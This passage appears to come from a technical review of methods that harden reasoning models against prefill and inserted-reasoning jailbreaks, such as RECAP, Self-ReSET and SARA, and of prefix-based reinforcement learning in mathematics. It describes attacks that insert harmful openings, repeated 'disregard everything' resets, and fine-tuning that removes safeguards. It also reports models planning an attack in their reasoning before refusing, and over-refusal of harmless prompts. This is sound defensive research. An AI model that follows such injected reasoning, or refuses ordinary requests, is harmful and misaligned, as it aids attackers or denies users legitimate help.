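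A related method, from *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to mark harmful text with a special token but otherwise write as before. A provider can block marked answers, but the method gives no protection against someone who runs the model themselves, since they can read those answers. The study excludes this case. Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor also need a provider's server, because they leave the weights unchanged. Someone who downloads the model and leaves out the extra step has the undefended model, with the attack success rates in the "none" rows above.

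Protection trained into a model's weights remains when someone else runs the model, but it may not extend to long openings. Yang and colleagues tested recovery training and circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own activations when it is about to write something harmful. After short openings, both methods kept attack success below 2% on StrongREJECT. After 500-token openings, attack success with circuit breakers was 3.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.2% on Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 60.1% and 6.7% with recovery training. Gautam and colleagues' consistency training also puts its protection in the weights.

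Owners can still remove this protection by training the model further, sometimes without meaning to. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions, and after 50 updates it refused only 10% of the time following a 100-token harmful opening, down from 90%. Their probe still stopped over 99% of these attacks after 1,000 updates, but only a provider can make sure that it runs.

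A provider that offers fine-tuning can also restrict the training itself. BSAFE includes a loss that preserves the model's predictions of backtrack tokens wherever the original model was likely to produce one. After models were trained on 100 harmful examples, prefill attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with this loss, compared with 80.3% with Qi and colleagues' method, which protects only the first few tokens.

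A provider with this much control can also reject prefills, as Anthropic and Google do for their newest models. It would then need these methods mainly for harmful answers that the model begins itself, and reset training reduces those too. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues sampled ten responses to each harmful request, the Llama model trained without resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the requests, compared with 16% for the reset-trained model.

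## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to overrule flawed reasoning?

A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it answers, so an opening in its reasoning can contain a whole argument for helping with a harmful request. To measure how much such an opening affects the answer, Peng and colleagues took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning on each of 313 harmful requests, had other models continue from there, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the final answers were safe. Five of the models were versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its larger R1 model. The sixth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, was trained differently.

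The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model that finishes the response | No inserted opening | Opening from Qwen-1.5B | Opening from Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

Inserting a model's own words made little difference for the 1.5B and 32B models, so the effect came mainly from the content of the opening. Openings tended to move a model toward the safety level of the model that wrote them. That would also explain why Qwen3-4B became less safe even with openings from the 32B model, because Qwen3-4B was originally the safer of the two.

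Peng and colleagues report that the 32B model's openings raised the other DeepSeek models' scores by 91.7% on average. Most of that average gain comes from the 1.5B model, whose score more than tripled. The other three gained about 34% on average.

Larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. The 32B model lost more than half its score when it continued from the 1.5B model's reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a January 2026 study of 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, found that inserted reasoning raised the attack success rate by a factor of 3.4 on average. For one 36-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

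Openings also affect over-refusal. Qwen3-4B answered 84.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts by itself and 93.2% when it continued from the 32B model's reasoning. The 32B model's rate fell from 97.2% to 88.0% when it continued from Qwen3-4B's reasoning.

### Practice with bad arguments

Peng and colleagues based a training method on this weakness, called RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling). They trained Llama-8B and Qwen-14B on 5,000 requests: 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 math problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests came with a counter-aligned prefill of up to 500 words, while the math problems had none.

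For the harmful requests, the DeepSeek version of Qwen-7B wrote the openings. It reasoned about each request five times, and the researchers used an attempt that a safety classifier rated unsafe. If the classifier rated all five safe, they used the one with the lowest probability of being safe. For the harmless requests, they used reasoning from a copy of the same model that they had fine-tuned on safety examples until it refused too readily. They prepared all the openings before training and kept them fixed.

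In one example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the supplied opening calls the question unsafe and announces a refusal. A model trained without supplied openings went on to refuse. Given the same opening, the RECAP model moved on to "alternative solutions" and explained how to stop the process with a keyboard shortcut or a task manager.

The reward depends only on the final answer. For harmful requests, it is a continuous safety score from Granite Guardian, an IBM classifier. For harmless requests, another model gives 1 for compliance, 0 for a refusal and 0.5 if it can't tell. Correct math answers get a reward.

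Supervised recovery examples show the model how to get from the bad opening to the good answer, but RECAP doesn't. *AdvChain* (2025) uses supervised examples in which the written reasoning starts to drift toward compliance or needless hesitation, then corrects the error.

### How the update works

The learning algorithm is DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same request. If attempt *i* earns reward *Rᵢ*, its advantage is

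Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group. Training then maximizes

J(θ) = E[ (1/N) · Σᵢ Σ_{t>ℓ} min( ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) · Aᵢ ) ]

Here ℓ is the length of the opening, so the inner sum covers only tokens after the opening, and *N* is the number of those tokens in the group. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the attempt. The clip function replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and one above 1.28 with 1.28.

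Suppose the burglary request comes with an opening that starts planning the break-in, and the model makes eight attempts. Two end in a safe answer and earn 1, while six end in instructions and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so each safe attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each harmful one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (The actual training used 16 attempts per request.)

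Every token in a safe attempt gets the same advantage of +1.73, including any unsafe planning the model wrote before it corrected itself. Text that appears equally often in safe and harmful attempts is pushed up in some attempts and down in others, and these pushes roughly cancel over many groups. A sentence that questions the user's purpose will appear mostly in safe attempts, so training makes it more likely. The clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Once a token in a safe attempt is 1.28 times as likely as before, the push on it stops.

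Masking the opening matters less here than in supervised training. All eight attempts share the same opening and their advantages sum to zero, so the gradients from its tokens would largely cancel even without masking.

DAPO discards any group of attempts in which every reward is zero or every reward is above a high threshold. Openings can therefore also help by leaving more groups to train on. Suppose a partly trained model answers some request harmfully 1% of the time. Only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will then contain a harmful answer, and the model learns nothing from the rest. If an opening raises the rate to 30%, more than 99% of groups will contain both kinds of answer.

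### Results against the same training without openings

The comparison model went through the same reinforcement learning, with the same requests and rewards but no openings. WildJailbreak and Fortress are sets of prompts that disguise or reframe harmful requests, and neither includes a prefill. Fortress also has a set of harmless prompts. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Llama-8B, before training | Llama-8B, no openings | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, before training | Qwen-14B, no openings | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
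|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on direct harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Safe on the same requests with inserted reasoning | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Safe on WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Safe on Fortress | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Helpful on harmless XSTest prompts | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
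| Helpful on harmless Fortress prompts | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Correct on MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a strong baseline. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found that it made reasoning models safer than several kinds of supervised safety training. Ordinary reinforcement learning left little to improve on direct requests, but about a fifth of answers were still unsafe when the reasoning had a harmful opening. RECAP reduced that to less than 2%.

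The openings in this test came from Qwen-1.5B and those in training from Qwen-7B, a close relative. Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on openings from a less closely related model, a small Llama. Its score under inserted reasoning was 99.7%, the same as with openings from Qwen-7B, compared with 80.2% after training without openings.

The gain in helpfulness is less certain than the gain in safety. Training without openings reduced Llama-8B's XSTest score to 78.0% in the main experiment, but the same baseline scored 89.2% with a yes-or-no safety reward and 90.4% in runs without math problems. RECAP scored between 91% and 96% in comparable runs, so its lead ranged from about 14 points to less than 2. On WildJailbreak, it led by at least 9 points in every comparison.

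The paper describes models trained with supplied openings as using about as much compute at inference as ordinarily trained models, which is true for math but not for direct harmful requests. On those requests, Qwen-14B wrote 554 tokens on average, compared with 371 when trained without the openings. Most of the increase was in the final answers, which nearly doubled in length.

Automated judges produced most of these scores. To check them, three people rated 250 responses and found 92.8% of RECAP's safe, compared with 82.0% of the baseline's. GPT-4o's figures for the same responses were 93.6% and 82.4%, so the judges' errors don't explain the difference, at least in this sample.

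### When the attacker keeps going

A model could learn to question its reasoning only right after an inserted passage. To check for this, Peng and colleagues located the first point at which the RECAP model questioned its own reasoning. In 31.1% of cases, that point fell in the first quarter of the text the model wrote. It fell in the second quarter in 32.1%, the third in 24.8% and the last in 12.0%. On WildJailbreak, where responses had no inserted opening, the model questioned its reasoning in 74.2% of responses, compared with 43.9% for the baseline.

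The repeated-reset experiment then tests whether an attacker can undo the recovery. The attacker lets the model finish, tells it to disregard everything so far, and inserts the same harmful opening again. The table shows the percentage of Llama-8B's answers that were safe.

| Times the opening was inserted | No openings in training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 98.1% |
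| 3 | 69.7% | 97.4% |

Across 313 requests, the attack increased RECAP's unsafe answers only slightly, from 4 to 8, while the baseline's rose from 65 to 95.

In another test, the attacker supplied the entire reasoning and the model had to answer immediately. With RECAP, Llama-8B gave safe answers 98.1% of the time and Qwen-14B 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% for the baseline. The RECAP scores are almost as high as when the model could continue the reasoning. Much of the protection must therefore come from how the model moves from reasoning to answer, since it could not correct the reasoning first.

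RECAP also helped against attacks that alter the request, such as disguising it as a programming task, nesting it in a harmless scenario or adding text found by an optimization algorithm. Across five such attacks, none of which were used to train either model, Llama-8B gave safe answers 52 to 71% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 79 to 88% after RECAP.

RECAP also did better than the reset tokens of Zhang, Chi and colleagues, at least on Llama-8B. With reset training, the model was safe on 67.5% of requests under inserted reasoning and 74.0% of WildJailbreak prompts. But the methods differ in more than the token, because reset training used supervised and preference training instead of reinforcement learning.

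Most of these attacks used one opening per request, from one small model. Struppek and colleagues gave their attacker 115 tries. With that many tries, an attacker might still succeed on many requests against a model that withstands a single opening 98.7% of the time. Peng and colleagues also didn't test openings written specifically to defeat the trained model, for example by answering its likely objections in advance.

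### How many openings, how long and from whom

To find out which choices mattered, Peng and colleagues retrained Llama-8B on the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests, but this time added openings only to the harmful ones.

| Setting | Safe, inserted reasoning | Safe, WildJailbreak | Safe, Fortress | Helpful, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No openings | 87.5% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 90.4% |
| Openings on 25% of harmful requests | 95.2% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 96.0% |
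| On 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 92.0% |
| On 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| On 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| 100 words | 93.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| 300 words | 96.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 92.0% |
| 500 words | 98.4% | 83.7% | 83.0% | 91.2% |
| 700 words | 97.1% | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.8% |

They chose 50% and 500 words as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness, though 75% did better on safety alone. The two rows for the chosen settings differ by more than 4 points on WildJailbreak, so smaller differences between rows don't mean much.

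The model did worse on jailbreak prompts when the share of harmful requests given an opening in training rose from 75% to 100%. The researchers attribute this to the model never practicing how to start its own reasoning about a harmful request. At 100%, it still did about as well on jailbreak prompts as it did at 50%, and much better than with no openings.

With 700-word openings, helpfulness fell by more than 4 points. The researchers suspect that the model relies too heavily on an opening that long. Safety fell on two of the three tests but rose on the third, Fortress, so the evidence that very long openings make a model less safe is mixed.

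The source of the opening had the largest effect. For this comparison, the researchers used a different set of harmful requests and opened responses with either unsafe reasoning from Qwen-1.5B or safe reasoning from a published safety dataset.

| Opening in training | Safe, direct requests | Safe, inserted reasoning | Safe, WildJailbreak | Helpful, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
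| None | 97.4% | 82.4% | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| Safe reasoning | 71.9% | 57.8% | 33.9% | 96.6% |

Training with safe openings worked far worse than training with no openings. A model that starts from someone else's sound reasoning usually reaches a safe answer without working anything out, so most of its attempts at a request earn similarly high rewards. Because the rewards differ so little, the model learns almost nothing from prefilled requests, and it gets less practice at reasoning safely by itself.

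Setlur and colleagues found that correct openings can help in mathematics. The two results are consistent if an opening's usefulness depends on how often the model succeeds after it. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate *p*, the variance of rewards within a group is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. On problems that the model almost never solves, a correct opening raises *p* toward one half. On harmful requests that it nearly always refuses, a bad opening lowers *p* toward one half, while a good one pushes it closer to 1.

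Two methods for mathematics adjust openings on this principle. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes openings from failed solutions and, in one version, chooses those after which the model succeeds about half the time. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) aim for a success rate of 75%. They begin the stronger model's response with part of a weaker model's wrong solution, using more of it when the stronger model recovers easily and less when it struggles. A fixed 500-word opening may become too easy to recover from as training goes on.

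Xu and colleagues also tried correct openings from the same weak model. On five reasoning tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 36.6% after training with correct openings, 39.6% with none and 42.2% with wrong ones. RECAP's safety tests produced the same order.

### Tests by other groups

Two other groups rebuilt RECAP in 2026 and found smaller or less consistent gains. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their own method. Their method also starts from unsafe reasoning, but takes it from the model being trained. A classifier checks the model's reasoning token by token and cuts it off where it first becomes unsafe. The truncated passage is stored as an opening that the model later has to recover from. The store holds up to 256 openings, and new ones replace the oldest, so the openings change as the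 model does.

The table shows safe answers on WildJailbreak.

| Model | No openings | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B (DeepSeek version) | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama-8B (DeepSeek version) | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

For Llama-8B, RECAP gained 5 points here, compared with 16 in the original study. The baseline was much stronger this time, perhaps because the training requests came partly from WildJailbreak's own training set, so there was less room to improve. Helpfulness on XSTest rose by 3 points for Llama-8B but fell slightly for the other two models.

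Zhang, Zhang and colleagues think that a better reasoner learns less from fixed openings because its own errors look different. The Qwen3-8B result is consistent with this explanation, but Peng and colleagues found a gain of about 10 points on the smaller Qwen3-4B with openings from the same 7B model. The two studies also used different rewards and training data, so neither result confirms or rules out the explanation.

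RECAP's weakest results came from openings that hide the harm inside reasonable-looking steps. On one set of these, it produced safe responses only 2.0% of the time with Qwen-7B and 10.5% with Llama-8B, compared with 3.0% and 1.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 23.5% and 37.0% for Self-ReSET. Most of the openings RECAP trains on make their purpose obvious, which probably leaves the model unprepared for disguised ones. Self-ReSET has a related gap, because the model never practices on unsafe passages that its classifier misses, and the classifier missed about a third of them in a separate check.

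In September 2026, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained two models on final-answer rewards, with and without openings. They also checked whether at least one sentence in the reasoning recognized the harm and used it as a reason to refuse or change course.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, no openings | Qwen3-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, no openings | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
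|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer, inserted reasoning | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Harm recognized, inserted reasoning | 51.8% | 57.8% | 53.7% | 70.9% |
| Safe answer, no inserted reasoning | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Harm recognized, no inserted reasoning | 75.2% | 71.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

Training with openings made Qwen-14B's answers safer when reasoning was inserted, but Qwen3-8B already gave safe answers almost every time when trained without them. Neither model's answers became safer on requests with no inserted reasoning, although there was very little room to improve. The setup was also lighter than the original, with four attempts per request instead of 16, openings of just over 100 tokens, and updates to only a small set of added weights.

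All the models trained in these safety studies have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and most began with weak safety training. Nobody has yet shown how much RECAP adds to a large model that already refuses reliably.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

The comparison by Zhou and colleagues also shows that rewarding only the answer can leave the reasoning unsafe. Under inserted reasoning, the RECAP-trained Qwen3-8B answered safely 99.4% of the time, but in about 29% of responses the safe answer followed reasoning that the judges classed as unsafe. In one example, the model continued planning an attack on an aircraft and then refused in its answer, for which it received the same reward as if it had rejected the plan at once.

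This may be good enough for someone who sees only the final answer. But if harmful instructions in the reasoning count as successful attacks, as they did for Struppek and colleagues, RECAP protects much less than its safety scores suggest.

Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the reward on harmful requests so that half of it depends on the reasoning. In their method, SARA, the reward is

R = ½ · R_reasoning · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R_answer

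R_reasoning and R_answer are safety scores from 0 to 1, *N* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the number of sentences before the first one that recognizes the harm. If no sentence does, *k* equals *N* and the first half of the reward is zero. Suppose both safety scores are 1 and the reasoning has ten sentences. If the third sentence is the first to recognize the harm, *k* is 2 and the reward is 0.9. If only the last sentence recognizes it, the reward is 0.55. RECAP would give both responses the full reward.

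When training included openings, the new reward raised the share of Qwen3-8B responses that recognized the harm under inserted reasoning from 57.8% to 75.1%. Scoring by two other models not used in training showed similar gains. Qwen3-8B's share of safe final answers fell slightly, from 99.4% to 97.4%. For Qwen-14B, recognition rose from 70.9% to 77.0% and safe answers fell from 99.0% to 95.9%.

Under this reward too, training with openings made the model worse at recognizing harm in requests without inserted reasoning. SARA-trained Qwen3-8B recognized the harm 89.0% of the time when trained without openings, but 72.8% of the time when half of its training requests included them.

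## Does this training change answers that the model begins itself?

Most people let a model write the whole response, so training with supplied openings helps them only if it also changes responses that the model starts by itself. RECAP's gains on jailbreak prompts suggest that it can, but half of the safety requests in that training had no opening, so the model also practiced starting its own answers. Setlur and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in mathematics, training models only on problems with openings and then testing them without openings.

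### Problems the model never solves

Setlur and colleagues designed their method, PrefixRL, for problems so hard that a model almost never earns a reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest.

The training set started from 1,000 competition problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts. For each problem, Setlur and colleagues cut one correct solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They mixed the 3,000 resulting problems with the 1,000 originals. Some openings were more than 12,000 tokens long, compared with at most 500 words in RECAP. Training maximizes

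J(θ) = Σₓ E[ r(x, y) ] + Σₓ Σₕ E[ r(x, o₁…oₕ, z) ]

In the first part, the model writes a whole solution *y* to problem *x*. In the second part, it gets the first *h* tokens of the stored solution *o* and writes only the rest, *z*. The reward *r* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The updates leave out the *h* tokens the model was given.

### What the consistency theorem covers

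Setlur and colleagues prove that the extra problems don't change the best solution to the original ones, assuming that every stored solution is correct and that a single model of the kind they are training can write all of them with certainty.

Each of the 4,000 problems is worth at most 1 point. A model that always writes the stored solutions gets all 4,000 points, because it solves every original problem and completes every opening correctly. Any other model with the highest total must therefore also have 4,000 points, including all 1,000 for the original problems.

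This doesn't cover models that fall short of a perfect score. A model could gain 100 points on problems with openings and lose 50 on the original problems, and J would still rise.

The argument also fails if the openings are harmful or mistaken. Writing out the rest of a wrong solution gets no reward, so the stored text no longer proves that a perfect score is possible. We would have to assume separately that a single model can answer well both with and without the bad opening. A large network may be able to do this, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

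A second theorem concerns speed. It limits how far the model can be from the best possible score after *T* updates, and one part of the limit is proportional to

√( KL(μ‖π₀) / T )

where π₀ is the starting model and μ is the model that writes the stored solutions. If the starting model found these solutions itself and succeeds once in *R* attempts, the divergence is only about log *R*. For *R* = 1,000 it is 6.9, and for *R* = 1,000,000 it is 13.8, so this part of the limit grows by just 41%. Finding the solution still takes 1,000 times as many attempts. The theorem also describes a more elaborate algorithm than the one in the experiments, with openings drawn from every point in a solution instead of three.

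### Training only with openings

Neither theorem predicts what happens if training leaves out the original problems. To find out, Setlur and colleagues trained a model on openings within a fixed range of lengths and tested it with openings of every length, including zero. Accuracy rose first for openings close to the training range, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no opening, a pattern called back-generalization. When all the training openings were very long, this took many more updates, but accuracy on problems with no opening had still measurably improved after 800 updates.

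Setlur and colleagues found that the early parts of the model's unaided solutions changed too, although the model had never trained on early parts. This suggests that the model doesn't only get better at finishing solutions and benefit when it happens to reach a similar midpoint by itself, as even a lookup table could.

Llama improved about as much when it trained on openings from Qwen3-4B as when it trained on its own. But back-generalization was less robust with Qwen's openings, and it remained limited after 800 updates if they were very long. Llama's openings helped Qwen noticeably less. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's solutions are less likely to reveal a useful strategy.

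### Does the model copy the openings?

If back-generalization were a form of copying, ideas in the openings should become more common in the model's own solutions. Setlur and colleagues tested this on two hard problems by tracking keywords that indicated a strategy.

For one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which concerns the numbers of links that points in a network can have. At the start of training, close to 90% of the model's continuations mentioned it too. That share fell steadily, while a strategy based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations, became more common. Solutions the model wrote without an opening changed in the same way.

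For the other problem, more than 90% of the openings lacked the keyword, yet its frequency in solutions with openings rose and fell with its frequency in solutions without them. A model can mention a theorem without relying on it, and two problems are a small sample. Still, simple copying would not make a theorem less common when most of the openings mention it.

Another test used pairs of different problems. In one pair, the first problem was about scheduling games in a sports league and the second was about friendships among 300 people. Both reduce to whether a network can exist in which every point has the same number of links. The model received the friendship problem with a full solution attempt, and was then trained to solve the league problem.

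After this training, the model had a 63% chance of solving the league problem at least once in four attempts. Its chance on the friendship problem, which it had only read, was 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem alone raised the model's chance on that problem to only 18%, and helped only a little on the friendship problem. Adding an unrelated problem about the geometry of a sphere gave no benefit over ordinary training.

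The probability the model gave to the text of the friendship solution barely changed, so it hadn't memorized that solution and reached the right answer by writing something else. Setlur and colleagues speculate that long reasoning often backtracks, so a model working from an opening can return to an internal state similar to the one it has when it starts from the problem alone. A reward earned from that state would also affect unaided solutions. The experiment involved only three problems, and a solved problem in the context is not quite the same as the first half of a solution.

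### Gains on new competition problems

The full PrefixRL mixture also improved results on problems outside the training set. On AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, Llama's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. The text doesn't name the model that scored 38.2%, so the more informative comparison is with fine-tuning on the same correct solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL scored 12 points higher than that method with the same amount of computation.

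On the original training problems, without openings, PrefixRL scored more than 45 points higher than the best alternative for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen. It also reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to search for correct solutions. However, a quarter of its training problems had no opening, so these gains combine back-generalization with direct practice.

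Fixed openings become less useful as the model improves, because it starts to succeed every time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) therefore adjusts their length during training to keep the success rate near 50%. The openings shrink to nothing over roughly the last fifth of training.

A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with openings was 2.1 times as accurate on new problems without them as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.6. These comparisons exclude the computation used to measure how hard each problem was beforehand.

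In *MOER* (2026), a model was more accurate with an expert's opening than without one throughout training, but the difference gradually disappeared. The paper concludes that the model had absorbed the reasoning that the openings supplied. But the openings also became shorter as training went on, which would shrink the difference even if the model had absorbed none of that reasoning.

### Training on the opening as well

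Unlike PrefixRL, Prefix-RFT, which first appeared in July 2025, trains the model to write the opening. In *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have the model attempt each problem eight times. The model writes seven attempts in full and begins the other with part of a solution by DeepSeek-R1. That part is nearly the whole solution at first and about half of it, on average, by the end of training.

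The opening's tokens get the same advantage as the rest of the attempt. If that attempt succeeds and the other seven fail, the average reward is 0.125, so the opening and its continuation both have an advantage of 0.875. If all eight succeed, the advantage is zero. The model therefore learns most from openings to problems that it can't yet solve by itself.

Huang and colleagues train on only the 20% of opening tokens where the model's prediction is most uncertain. They compared this with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy on six math tests, with no openings supplied.

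| Training | Attempts with an opening | Opening tokens updated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0 of 8 | – | 45.5% |
| Prefix-RFT | 1 of 8 | Most uncertain 20% | 51.8% |
| Every token updated | 1 of 8 | All | 45.7% |
| Opening masked | 1 of 8 | None | 45.4% |
| Opening masked, all attempts | 8 of 8 | None | 33.8% |

Masking the opening removed the whole benefit, and starting every attempt from a masked opening was much worse than using no openings. This appears to contradict PrefixRL, which always masks the opening.

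Part of the difference may come from how the methods compare attempts. If one attempt starts from a supplied opening and seven don't, that opening may be the main reason it succeeds. Masking then gives the credit to the continuation, even if finishing from there was easy. In PrefixRL, all the attempts in a group start from the same opening, so any difference in reward comes from what the model wrote after it.

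The model in the last row of the table is closer to PrefixRL in this respect, but it never practiced starting a solution, and its openings were much longer to begin with. Huang and colleagues blame the mismatch between training with openings and testing without them. Still, 33.8% is well above the untrained model's 19.0%, so some of the learning carried over to problems without openings, though some of that gain could come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

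The training problems differed too. Setlur and colleagues picked problems that the model almost never solved, whereas Huang and colleagues used about 46,000 problems without selecting for failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning already worked well on those, so an opening had less room to help. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so it's unclear from the two studies whether the opening should count toward the loss.

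The quality of the demonstrations had little effect on Prefix-RFT's scores. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 41.1% with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and 39.8% with solutions from another model of 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 30.0%.

### Learning from a teacher's openings

Distillation trains a student model to match a stronger teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher gives a probability for each token, so the student gets feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end.

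In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first gave untrained student models the opening 2,048 to 8,192 tokens of solutions by the teacher, Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose sharply with the first few thousand tokens and more slowly after that. This shows that the students could often finish a solution that the teacher had started well, but it doesn't show that they had learned to write such openings themselves.

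One training method has the student write only the beginning of each solution, which the teacher then scores. Training on the first 1,024 tokens raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on AIME 2024 from 5.2% to 36.5%. Training on whole solutions raised it to 44.2%, but training on the beginnings took only about 5% as much computation. This method improves complete solutions by training only their beginnings, whereas PrefixRL trains endings and improves beginnings.

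The score depended heavily on which part of the response was used for training. After 30 updates, it was 34.8% with training on the first 1,024 tokens, 16.0% with the next 1,024 and 23.8% with the last 1,024. Training on the last part alone still helped. Some of that gain could come from changes to the earlier reasoning, as in back-generalization, but the student may also just have become better at finishing and stating its answer.

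Training only on the beginnings of responses can also damage the rest. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on the first 1,024 tokens improved from 0.2% to 8.1% on AIME 2024, but its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 11.2% to 1.1%. Gradually lengthening the trained part avoided this, and the student then scored 23.6%.

In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) train student models on openings written by a teacher model. The students learn to use tools such as a search engine or Python over several steps. The researchers replay the teacher's recorded actions and the tools' responses up to some step, have the student choose the next action, and train it to match the teacher's probabilities.

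One analysis describes two errors that favor opposite choices of history. A history written by the teacher may differ from the situations the student reaches on its own, but one written by the student may be so unusual that the teacher's guidance is poor. The analysis bounds the total error by the sum of the two, so neither kind of history is always better.

Differences between the student and teacher accumulate over a task, so Liao and colleagues sample early steps more often. The chance of choosing step *t* is proportional to κᵗ, where κ is at most 1. If κ is 0.8, the sixth step is about a third as likely as the first. The method matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary on-policy distillation. It was more accurate in mathematics when the gap between student and teacher was large, and about as accurate on search tasks. It used no tools while the student trained, and each attempt was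 at least four times as fast as with the ordinary method.

The students could thus use what they learned from the teacher's openings when they had to start by themselves. But they also got direct practice at starting tasks, because the method samples the first step most often, and that step has no earlier actions to replay.

### Correct openings and flawed ones

Correct openings helped in mathematics, but safe ones did harm in Peng and colleagues' tests. Both results make sense if an opening helps when it brings the model to a decision it still has to make and wouldn't otherwise get to practice.

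On a problem that the model never solves, a correct opening gets it past the step it can't find, but it still has to work out the rest. On a harmful request, safe reasoning in the opening usually determines the response before the model takes over, whereas unsafe reasoning leaves the model to either follow it or reject it.

This explanation implies that correct openings should also stop helping in mathematics when they leave the model too little to do. The slow transfer from very long openings is consistent with that, although those openings also differ most from an unaided start. DenoiseRL provides better evidence. In that work, correct openings did worse than no opening and wrong ones did better, so whether correct openings help does not depend simply on whether the task is mathematics or safety.

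In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues also found a benefit from poor openings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and added an opening from a weaker model 20% of the time. Another model judged 200 openings from each source and rated most of those from the small Gemma and Llama models as misleading or no real help. Openings from the Qwen models were more accurate.

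The table shows average accuracy on six tests without openings, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts.

| Source of the openings | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No openings | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B itself | 38.1% | 68.8% |

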